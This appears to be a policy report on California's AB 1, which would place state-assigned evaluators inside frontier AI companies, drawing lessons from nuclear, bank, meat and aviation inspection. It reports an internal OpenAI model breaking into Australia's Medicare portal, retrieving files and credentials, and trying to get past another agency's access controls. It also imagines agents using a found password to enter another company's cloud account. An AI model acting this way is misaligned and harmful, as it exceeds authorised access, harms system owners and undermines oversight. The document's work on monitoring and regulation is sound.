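The switch from revenue to spending closes a large gap. A start-up can spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything, and SB 53 would treat it as a small developer throughout. The lower computing threshold also makes it harder to avoid the law by training a model efficiently.

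AB 1 adds a duty to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before the company uses it internally, as well as before release. Mowshowitz notes that the bill treats "recursive self-improvement" as a catastrophic risk. The term describes AI that designs its own, more capable successors with little or no human input.

### The evaluators' terms of work

State assignment would prevent "evaluator shopping", but the summary from Bauer-Kahan's office does not specify who would qualify as an evaluator, who would pay them, what they could read or what would happen if a company refused them entry. The bill has a separate section on the logistics of embedded evaluators, and the terms in it will largely determine whether state-assigned evaluators are more independent than the ones Anthropic invited.

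Few organisations are qualified to evaluate AI companies, which limits how much the state can gain by choosing the evaluator. METR already works at Anthropic and has investigated OpenAI, and Accenture sells services based on Anthropic's Claude. The state could send METR to a developer it has never worked with and assign a new evaluator to Anthropic. Each company would then have an evaluator with fewer personal ties to its staff, but the evaluator would need months to learn the company's systems.

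A developer with a fair complaint about an evaluator, for example that they left confidential files on an unlocked laptop, should be able to ask the state for a replacement. But the developer should not be able to suspend the evaluator's access while the state considers the request. Otherwise a company could remove an evaluator in the middle of an awkward investigation by complaining.

The state could pay the evaluators from fees on large developers, as bank regulators pay their examiners from fees on banks. The fee should probably rise with the developer's spending. A team that costs $5 million a year would take up 0.05 percent of a $10 billion research budget, but 5 percent of a $100 million one.

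The bill's other requirements suggest what access evaluators would need. To check an assessment made before a model's internal use, they would need to know when the model was nearly ready, read the raw test results and be able to repeat some of the tests. They could find out whether anyone had objected by attending the meeting where managers approve the model. To find unreported incidents, they would need the alerts from the company's monitoring of its AI agents and engineers' internal messages about them.

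California's public records law generally lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds, so a competitor could ask for an evaluator's report, a problem the voluntary arrangements do not have. SB 53 dealt with the risk of disclosure by exempting companies' incident reports. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits access to officials' writings, and SB 53 includes findings that do this. AB 1 needs the same protection for what evaluators send to the state. The bill could still require the state to publish a summary, with the state rather than the company removing trade secrets.

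If a company refused access, the evaluator should be able to report the refusal to the state that day, even if a penalty had to wait for a judge. A refusal just before a major training run may be more informative than the file the evaluator asked for.

### From an alert to an emergency order

The evaluators would observe, but the power to intervene would belong to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which usually coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Under AB 1, OES could issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident or to make a company disclose information about one. These could include suspending a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

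Suppose an evaluator reads the overnight alerts and sees that agents running on an unreleased model have logged in to another company's cloud account. The agents were supposed to be fixing software bugs. The evaluator asks the security team, which discovers that the agents found a password in an old file and are still copying data.

The company should stop those agents immediately. It would have to report the incident to the government within 24 hours. If the account belonged to a hospital and the agents had disabled equipment that patients relied on, the company would have one hour to alert an authority.

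By noon the company has stopped the agents that broke in, but it wants to keep using the model for other work. The evaluator thinks this is unsafe because thousands of other agents run on the same model with the same permissions. OES could first order the company to hand over its logs and a list of every outside system the agents had reached, so officials could warn the systems' owners. It could then suspend internal use of the model until the company had changed the permissions and the evaluator had tested them.

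A narrow order like this would let engineers study the model in isolation and let customers keep using older models. OES would probably be more willing to issue it than to shut down a whole company.

The company might decide that the break-in was a minor test error and report nothing, so the evaluator needs to be able to report directly to OES. OES also needs someone who can understand the evaluator's warning and act on it within hours. At Davis-Besse, the people who saw the leak were in a different office from those who could have interpreted it.

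AB 1 has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could house such specialists. Hiring them will be difficult. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined OES, but another co-writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company racing to train its next model. Mowshowitz summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and the bill has its own section on penalties. A penalty that grew every day would work better than a single fine against a company that ignored an emergency order, because the company would owe more the longer the model ran.

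California can already act against a company after an accident. Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during testing, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Bonta could ask for a monitor as part of a settlement. That could put an on-site agent in OpenAI before AB 1 takes effect, but the agent would cover only that company and the conduct in the lawsuit.

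### Auditors that no developer has to hire

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve private "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for approval. Moses explains that an assessment is relevant to the developer's liability in a later lawsuit but does not settle it, which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer. The bill protects companies much less than Ball's proposal, which offered protection from lawsuits in return for private certification, but it leaves victims a better chance of compensation if the certifier was careless.

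AB 1405, also by Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a state register and meet standards of independence and reporting. The register starts in 2029. It should make it easier to identify an auditor with a conflict of interest, but companies can still choose not to hire an auditor, whereas the annual audits in Illinois are compulsory.

These laws would fit well with AB 1, because they set standards for outside assessors and AB 1 would guarantee those assessors some work at the companies where the risks are greatest. The state could use the SB 813 criteria to decide who may become an embedded evaluator, without waiting for the register. But checking a finished system for compliance requires different skills from noticing that an internal agent is behaving strangely, so approval for one kind of work should not automatically qualify an organisation for the other.

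Newsom went further on 18 September, soon after signing the auditor laws, when he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out in November. They call for safety standards set by the state, compulsory outside checks throughout a model's development and use, and authority to order an immediate shutdown. Gillian Hadfield, who has promoted regulatory markets, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

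The recommendations also propose letting the state limit recursive self-improvement. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, takes up that idea. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers, and to have independent evaluators verify the figures. METR had planned a similar check at Anthropic, but the company dropped it, which SB 27 would not allow.

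OES could then cap the share of computing power that goes to frontier research. The cap would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on it, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators with access to the computing records would be the obvious people to check compliance. But the two bills are separate, so California could adopt embedded evaluators without a cap.

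### Preemption by Congress

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. California uses the same power over its cities in SB 53, which bars them from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The most direct threat to AB 1 is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, outside auditors would examine leading developers twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

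The draft would probably block the main parts of AB 1. An order to stop training a model is clearly about development, and so is a required assessment before internal use. An order to withdraw a model from sale might survive as a rule about use, and stronger protections for whistleblowers as employment law. Embedded evaluators are harder to classify because they would watch both development and use. A developer could refuse to admit them while the courts decided, and a lawsuit could easily last for most of the three years.

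There is a good case for a single national system. If California, New York and Illinois each sent their own evaluators to OpenAI, three teams would ask for the same logs, and each would give hackers another way to break in. But audits twice a year are a poor substitute for a permanent team. Congress could avoid both problems by suspending state evaluators only at companies where a federal team with at least the same access had started work.

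Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December nobody had formally introduced it, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

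Until Congress passes a law, the Trump administration can challenge California only in court, and the Justice Department has a task force to do so. It could argue that AB 1 places an unfair burden on trade between states. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. California's legal position would be strongest with companies whose offices are in the state, and it would have more difficulty stationing an evaluator in Texas.

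### Support, objections and timetable

AB 1 has unusually strong backing for a new bill. Mowshowitz reports that Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author. Bonta is a sponsor, which in California means an official or group outside the legislature that helps develop and promote a bill. The other sponsors are two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53.

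Some employees of the companies that AB 1 would regulate also support it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI endorsed AB 1 and SB 27 based on what he had heard about them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. These are personal views, and their employers could still lobby against the bills. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for legislation on embedded evaluators, but a company can support that idea and still dispute who assigns the evaluators.

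The emergency orders are likely to meet the most resistance. Moses observes that AI companies tend to oppose giving the government the power to shut down their models. They could reasonably worry that a nervous official would suspend a model used by millions of people because of an incident that turned out to be harmless. A time limit on each order and a requirement to give written reasons would both reduce that risk.

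Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the rules favour the largest companies, because regulation can keep smaller rivals out of a market. This objection is weak against AB 1, which reserves its strictest duties for the companies that spend the most. It would be stronger if training costs rose until even a modest start-up had to spend $100 million a year to compete.

Even supporters expect the bill's text to change. Mowshowitz endorsed AB 1 on the assumption that its authors would fix its "technical issues". Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law, said an enormous amount of work remained. In October, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that legislators were still learning about the pitfalls of AI evaluation.

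AB 1 also has to compete for attention, since legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. That proposal could make AB 1 look moderate, or it could lead the industry to oppose all the bills at once.

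The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027. Both houses would have to pass AB 1, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would then decide whether to sign it. Focal News reports that Becerra supports new AI rules, but that does not commit him to this bill.

California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so evaluators might not arrive until 2028. An urgency clause would let AB 1 take effect immediately, but the bill would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If he is right, then without an urgency clause the evaluators could arrive after the development the bill was most meant to catch.

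## How the cases compare, and what powers an on-site agent needs

On-site agents get their authority from different places, and this largely determines how long they stay.

| On-site agent | Appointed by | Paid by | Legal basis | Length of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspector | NRC | NRC, largely from industry fees | Federal regulation and the plant's licence | Permanent post, at most ten years per inspector |
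| Meat inspector | FSIS or a state agency | The government | Federal Meat Inspection Act | As long as the plant operates |
| Bank examiner | A banking agency | The agency, largely from fees on banks | Federal statute | Permanent team, with some rotation |
| FAA inspector at Boeing | FAA | FAA | Federal aviation law | As long as Boeing builds aircraft |
| ZTE's coordinator | Commerce Department | ZTE | Settlement | Ten years |
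| Justice Department monitor | The department, usually from the company's nominees | The company | Settlement or plea agreement | Three years in recent cases |
| Court's monitor | A judge | The company | Sentence or injunction | Two years at Apple, five at PG&E |
| Invited evaluator at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture, but METR takes no payment | Agreement with the company | As long as Anthropic agrees |
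| AB 1 evaluator | California | Open | State statute, if the bill passes | Open |

They also differ in what they can read, what they can stop and whom they tell.

| On-site agent | Document access | Stop power | Reports to | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspector | The plant's records and premises | None alone, but the NRC can order a shutdown | NRC | Reports on problems above a threshold |
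| Meat inspector | The whole plant and some company records | Can stop a machine or a line | FSIS | Some inspection records |
| Bank examiner | All the bank's affairs | None alone, but the agency can order a bank to stop a practice | The agency | Very little unless the bank fails |
| FAA inspector at Boeing | Production and quality records | Can refuse an aircraft's certificate | FAA | Major orders and proposed fines |
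| ZTE's coordinator | Everything relevant to export law | None, but Commerce can reimpose the ban | Commerce and ZTE | Nothing |
| Justice Department monitor | Whatever relates to the settlement | None | The department and the company | Usually nothing |
| Court's monitor | Whatever the order covers | None, but the judge can add conditions | The court | Some reports |
| Invited evaluator at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, at Anthropic's discretion | None | Anthropic and the public | Findings, with redactions |
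| AB 1 evaluator | Open | None, but the Office of Emergency Services can issue orders | The state | Open |

"Open" marks terms that the summary of AB 1 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan does not specify.

The on-site agents who can stop something themselves tend to see the least. Meat inspectors and FAA inspectors mostly judge the carcass or aircraft in front of them. Bank examiners and ZTE's coordinator can read almost anything relevant, but they have to persuade someone else to act. This difference makes sense because wrongly tagging a machine delays a meat plant by an hour, while wrongly closing a bank could ruin it. But an agent reading an AI company's files may find a danger that develops within hours, so that agent should also be able to order a short pause.

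METR is at Anthropic only by invitation, but the public has learned more from its redacted reports than from eight years of reports by ZTE's coordinator. Agencies promise secrecy so that companies will be candid, whereas a company that invites an evaluator usually wants the public to know about the evaluation.

### Failing to see and failing to act

Some of the failures occurred because nobody saw the problem. The FAA inspector who passed the Alaska Airlines plane could not have known about the missing bolts without removing the cabin wall. At other companies, the overseers saw the problem but it continued. Inspectors at Boar's Head wrote up the same kinds of violations for a year, and PG&E's monitor reported hazards he could not remove. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed in both ways, since they understood its shortage of liquidity but probably not the danger from its bonds.

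At Davis-Besse, the inspectors saw signs of a leak but did not understand them. The authority to halt operations would not have helped, because they saw no reason to use it.

These cases probably overrepresent failures to act on known hazards. After a disaster, investigators search the files for ignored warnings and often find some. A hazard that nobody noticed leaves no warnings in the files, and if it never causes an accident, nobody investigates it. AI companies may therefore have more trouble noticing problems than the older cases suggest, especially since their methods for monitoring AI agents are new.

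Failing to see a problem and failing to act on it need different remedies. Access, testing and expertise help supervisors see a problem, while deadlines and a direct line to someone with authority help them act on it. If a legislature provides only access, supervisors may find and report problems that nobody then fixes.

### Powers to find a problem

For each power, legislators can ask whether something less intrusive would have worked, which is the test that *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* applies to supervision as a whole.

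Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping before the door plug blew out. An outsider has to know or guess that such reports exist before requesting them. Standing document access would let an on-site agent search for them without making a request. Weekly deliveries of listed records would be less intrusive, but they would miss whatever the legislature did not think to list. A reasonable compromise would give on-site agents direct access to the records most relevant to safety and let them request anything else.

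Files also leave out what employees decided not to write down. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the alarming simulator test, and none of them told the agency. On-site agents should be able to choose whom to interview and to keep managers and the company's lawyers out of the room. Employees should be free to bring their own lawyer. Interviews take up engineers' time. Employees may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the agent should check serious claims against the records.

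Unannounced entry lets an inspector see what people do when they are not expecting a visitor. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant after finding control room staff asleep, which it probably would not have seen on a scheduled visit. At an AI company, the equivalent is often an unannounced test. An on-site agent might have a harmless AI agent attempt something forbidden, then time the monitoring team's response. One or two senior security staff would need to know in advance, so that the company did not shut down its systems over a drill.

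Attending meetings helps an on-site agent understand why the company made a decision. JPMorgan told its examiners in January 2012 that a new model would reduce the measured risk of its London trades, and they did not investigate. An examiner at the meeting where managers approved the model could have asked how they had checked it. On-site agents should listen and ask questions but not vote, because they would later have to judge the results. Managers might respond by settling everything in private beforehand. To discourage this, the law could forbid a company from using a new AI model internally until managers had approved it at a recorded meeting open to the on-site agent.

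None of this works unless the company keeps records. Boeing's workers never recorded that they had opened the door plug, so nothing prompted an inspection. An AI company should have to log what its AI agents do and keep the logs for a fixed period, perhaps two years, or longer if an on-site agent asks. Storing everything could be expensive, so the company could keep full logs for AI agents that can reach outside systems and shorter summaries for the rest.

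Employees often notice a problem before any outsider does. Complaints about Boeing's factories led to the inspector general's audit of the FAA. AB 1 would strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and an on-site agent gives them somebody nearby to talk to. But colleagues may notice who visits the agent's office, so employees also need a phone line or messaging account that the company does not run. Whistleblower protection should also cover on-site agents whose superiors want them to soften a finding, as Carmen Segarra said hers did at the New York Fed.

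### A route to someone who can stop it

Boar's Head's inspectors could not suspend inspection at the whole plant, and PG&E's monitor could not order a crew to cut down a tree. Every on-site agent needs the name and phone number of an official who can issue a stop order and answers at any hour. The official should have to reply to the agent's warning in writing by a deadline, perhaps four hours for an active incident and ten working days for a persistent weakness. A copy of the warning should go to a second office so that one reluctant manager cannot suppress it.

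On-site agents should also have a small stop power of their own, modelled on the meat inspector's tag. They could pause one activity at an AI company for up to 24 hours, for example by disconnecting an unreleased model from outside networks. The pause would end unless the official extended it, and the on-site agent could not impose another pause based on the same facts.

A company might lose a day's work with one model because of a mistaken pause. Companies will object that even a day matters in a race with competitors, and that an on-site agent could use repeated pauses as a threat. Publishing the number of pauses, and how many the official later upheld, would make such abuse easier to notice. It would also show if on-site agents never used the power.

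### What to read at an AI company

On-site agents should be able to see any evidence the company's safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. The more a safety decision depends on a piece of evidence, the stronger the case for letting agents examine the original instead of a summary.

| Record | What it should include | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Each large run, its purpose, data sources and computing power | Did the company begin a run it had not assessed? |
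| Evaluation logs | Every test, including failures and repeats | Did the company report only the best of several attempts? |
| Internal deployment records | Who or what uses each unreleased model, its permissions, and any safeguards the company removed | Can a model without full safeguards reach the internet? |
| Incident reports | Near misses, early drafts and decisions not to report | Who decided that an incident was too minor to disclose? |
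| Safety monitoring alerts | Alerts that staff dismissed, response times and activity that nobody monitors | Is the team ignoring a recurring warning? |

To check test results rather than just read them, on-site agents also need to run the models on the company's machines. They need to run versions that do not refuse dangerous requests as well, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

Customers' conversations may show how a model behaves outside the company, but the company can remove names and other identifying details first.

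If on-site agents search all these records with a tool the company supplies, the state should test the tool by planting a few known records and checking that it finds them.

### Safeguards and their costs

Rotating on-site agents every three or four years may suit AI better than the NRC's ten-year limit, because knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date quickly anyway. Replacing agents one at a time would preserve more of that knowledge than replacing the whole team at once.

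Senior bank examiners face a one-year ban on later employment, which is a sensible minimum for AI supervisors. If ten supervisors left each year and the state paid each $500,000 to wait, this would cost $5 million a year. The ban should also cover job offers made during the assignment.

Even if the state collects the fees and pays the on-site agents itself, companies can lobby the legislature to lower the fees, and an agency that depends on a few companies for its funding may worry about losing one to another state. Setting the fees by formula for several years at a time would help limit the lobbying.

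Requiring security clearance would make it harder for a spy to get one of these jobs. But clearance can take months, and in the United States it generally requires citizenship, which would exclude many AI researchers. The state could reserve full clearance for people who handle model weights or classified tests, and use a quicker background check for those who read incident reports.

A log of every file that on-site agents open would deter snooping and help trace a leak. But managers who could read the log would know what an investigation was about and whom to warn. Alarms about mass copying should go to the company's security team immediately, while the detailed log goes to the state. The company could see the log once the investigation ended.

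The law must also limit what officials do with what they read. An on-site agent should not pass a training method to a competitor or hand ordinary business records to tax inspectors. But the law needs an exception for warning victims, including those abroad, so that an agent who discovers an attack on a hospital can tell the hospital.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays the company's account that when the model could not find the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it ran commands, retrieved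 internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The model entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, 92 days after the model entered the portal.

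An on-site agent could have helped most with the 29-day delay. With access to incident reports, the agent could have read the security team's record on about 12 August, and by attending the meetings about it would have learned that the company planned to wait. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). An agent with a route to a responsible official could have reported the breach without waiting for that account, and Australia might have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

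Waiting did not produce a complete account. The email of 10 September, quoted in Information Age, said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to Gibson, OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

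AB 1's 24-hour reporting deadline might have produced the same result without an on-site agent, but only if OpenAI had decided that the breach counted. Companies can judge such questions in their own favor. OpenAI's models also took data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the company considered this too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". Gibson notes that the models had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. An on-site agent who saw those attempts could have reported them regardless of the company's judgment.

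A report under AB 1 would also have gone to California, which would then have had to warn Australia. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They then spent several days confirming the flaw. A call from one government to another's round-the-clock cyber security desk could have saved some of this time, but no power an agent held inside OpenAI would have.

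The first 54 days depended mainly on OpenAI's own detection. It discovered the breach through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. An on-site agent who checked 100,000 random runs out of a billion would have had a one in 10,000 chance of seeing any particular run. Reading the alerts would not have helped if none had been raised. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and urgently called in staff. This implies that its monitoring in June did not.

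An on-site agent might still have prevented the breach by asking the right question in May. Internal deployment records could have shown that a model without full safeguards had live internet access, and an unannounced test could have shown whether anyone would notice the model misbehaving. But the agent would have needed to recognise the danger before the company did, which is much harder than reading a report the company has already written. OpenAI has since replaced live access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages.

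### How many people five companies would need

Two resident inspectors at each of five companies, ten people in all, would be too few, because nuclear residents rely on specialists who visit from regional offices, and a reactor changes much more slowly than an AI company's internal systems. Teams the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014 would total 75 to 100 people. Teams the size of the OCC's at JPMorgan, about 65 people, would total 325, but JPMorgan has far more separate businesses to examine than a typical frontier developer.

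A team of 12 at each company seems a reasonable starting point. Three people could handle incidents and monitoring alerts, three could repeat safety tests, two could follow training and internal deployment, two could examine security, and one could focus on interviews and meetings. The twelfth would lead the team.

| Staff | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| On-site teams | 12 at each of five companies | 60 |
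| Round-the-clock desk | Two posts, each needing five people to cover all shifts | 10 |
| Shared specialists | Experts in areas such as biology and cyber security, who also compare companies | 15 |
| Lawyers and security staff | One small office for all five | 5 |
| Allowance for vacancies and training | 15 percent of the 90 people above | 14 |
| **Total** | | **104** |

This estimate assumes that each company does most of its frontier work at one main site, keeps its records in a searchable form and provides the computing power for tests. A company with large research offices in three countries would need more people, and better software for reading logs might reduce the number. Ten companies would need about 170 people rather than 208, because the shared staff would not have to double.

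METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took about 27 person-weeks. If a team of 12 spent a third of its time on such studies, it could complete about six a year. That is enough to examine the main risks in turn, but not to investigate every suspicious result in depth.

At $1 million a person, including salary and overheads, the whole staff would cost about $104 million a year. Finding qualified people would be harder than finding the money, so the state would probably have to build up the teams over several years. It should fill the incident posts and the round-the-clock desk first, because those people could pass on a warning like OpenAI's August record before the staff who repeat the safety tests arrived.
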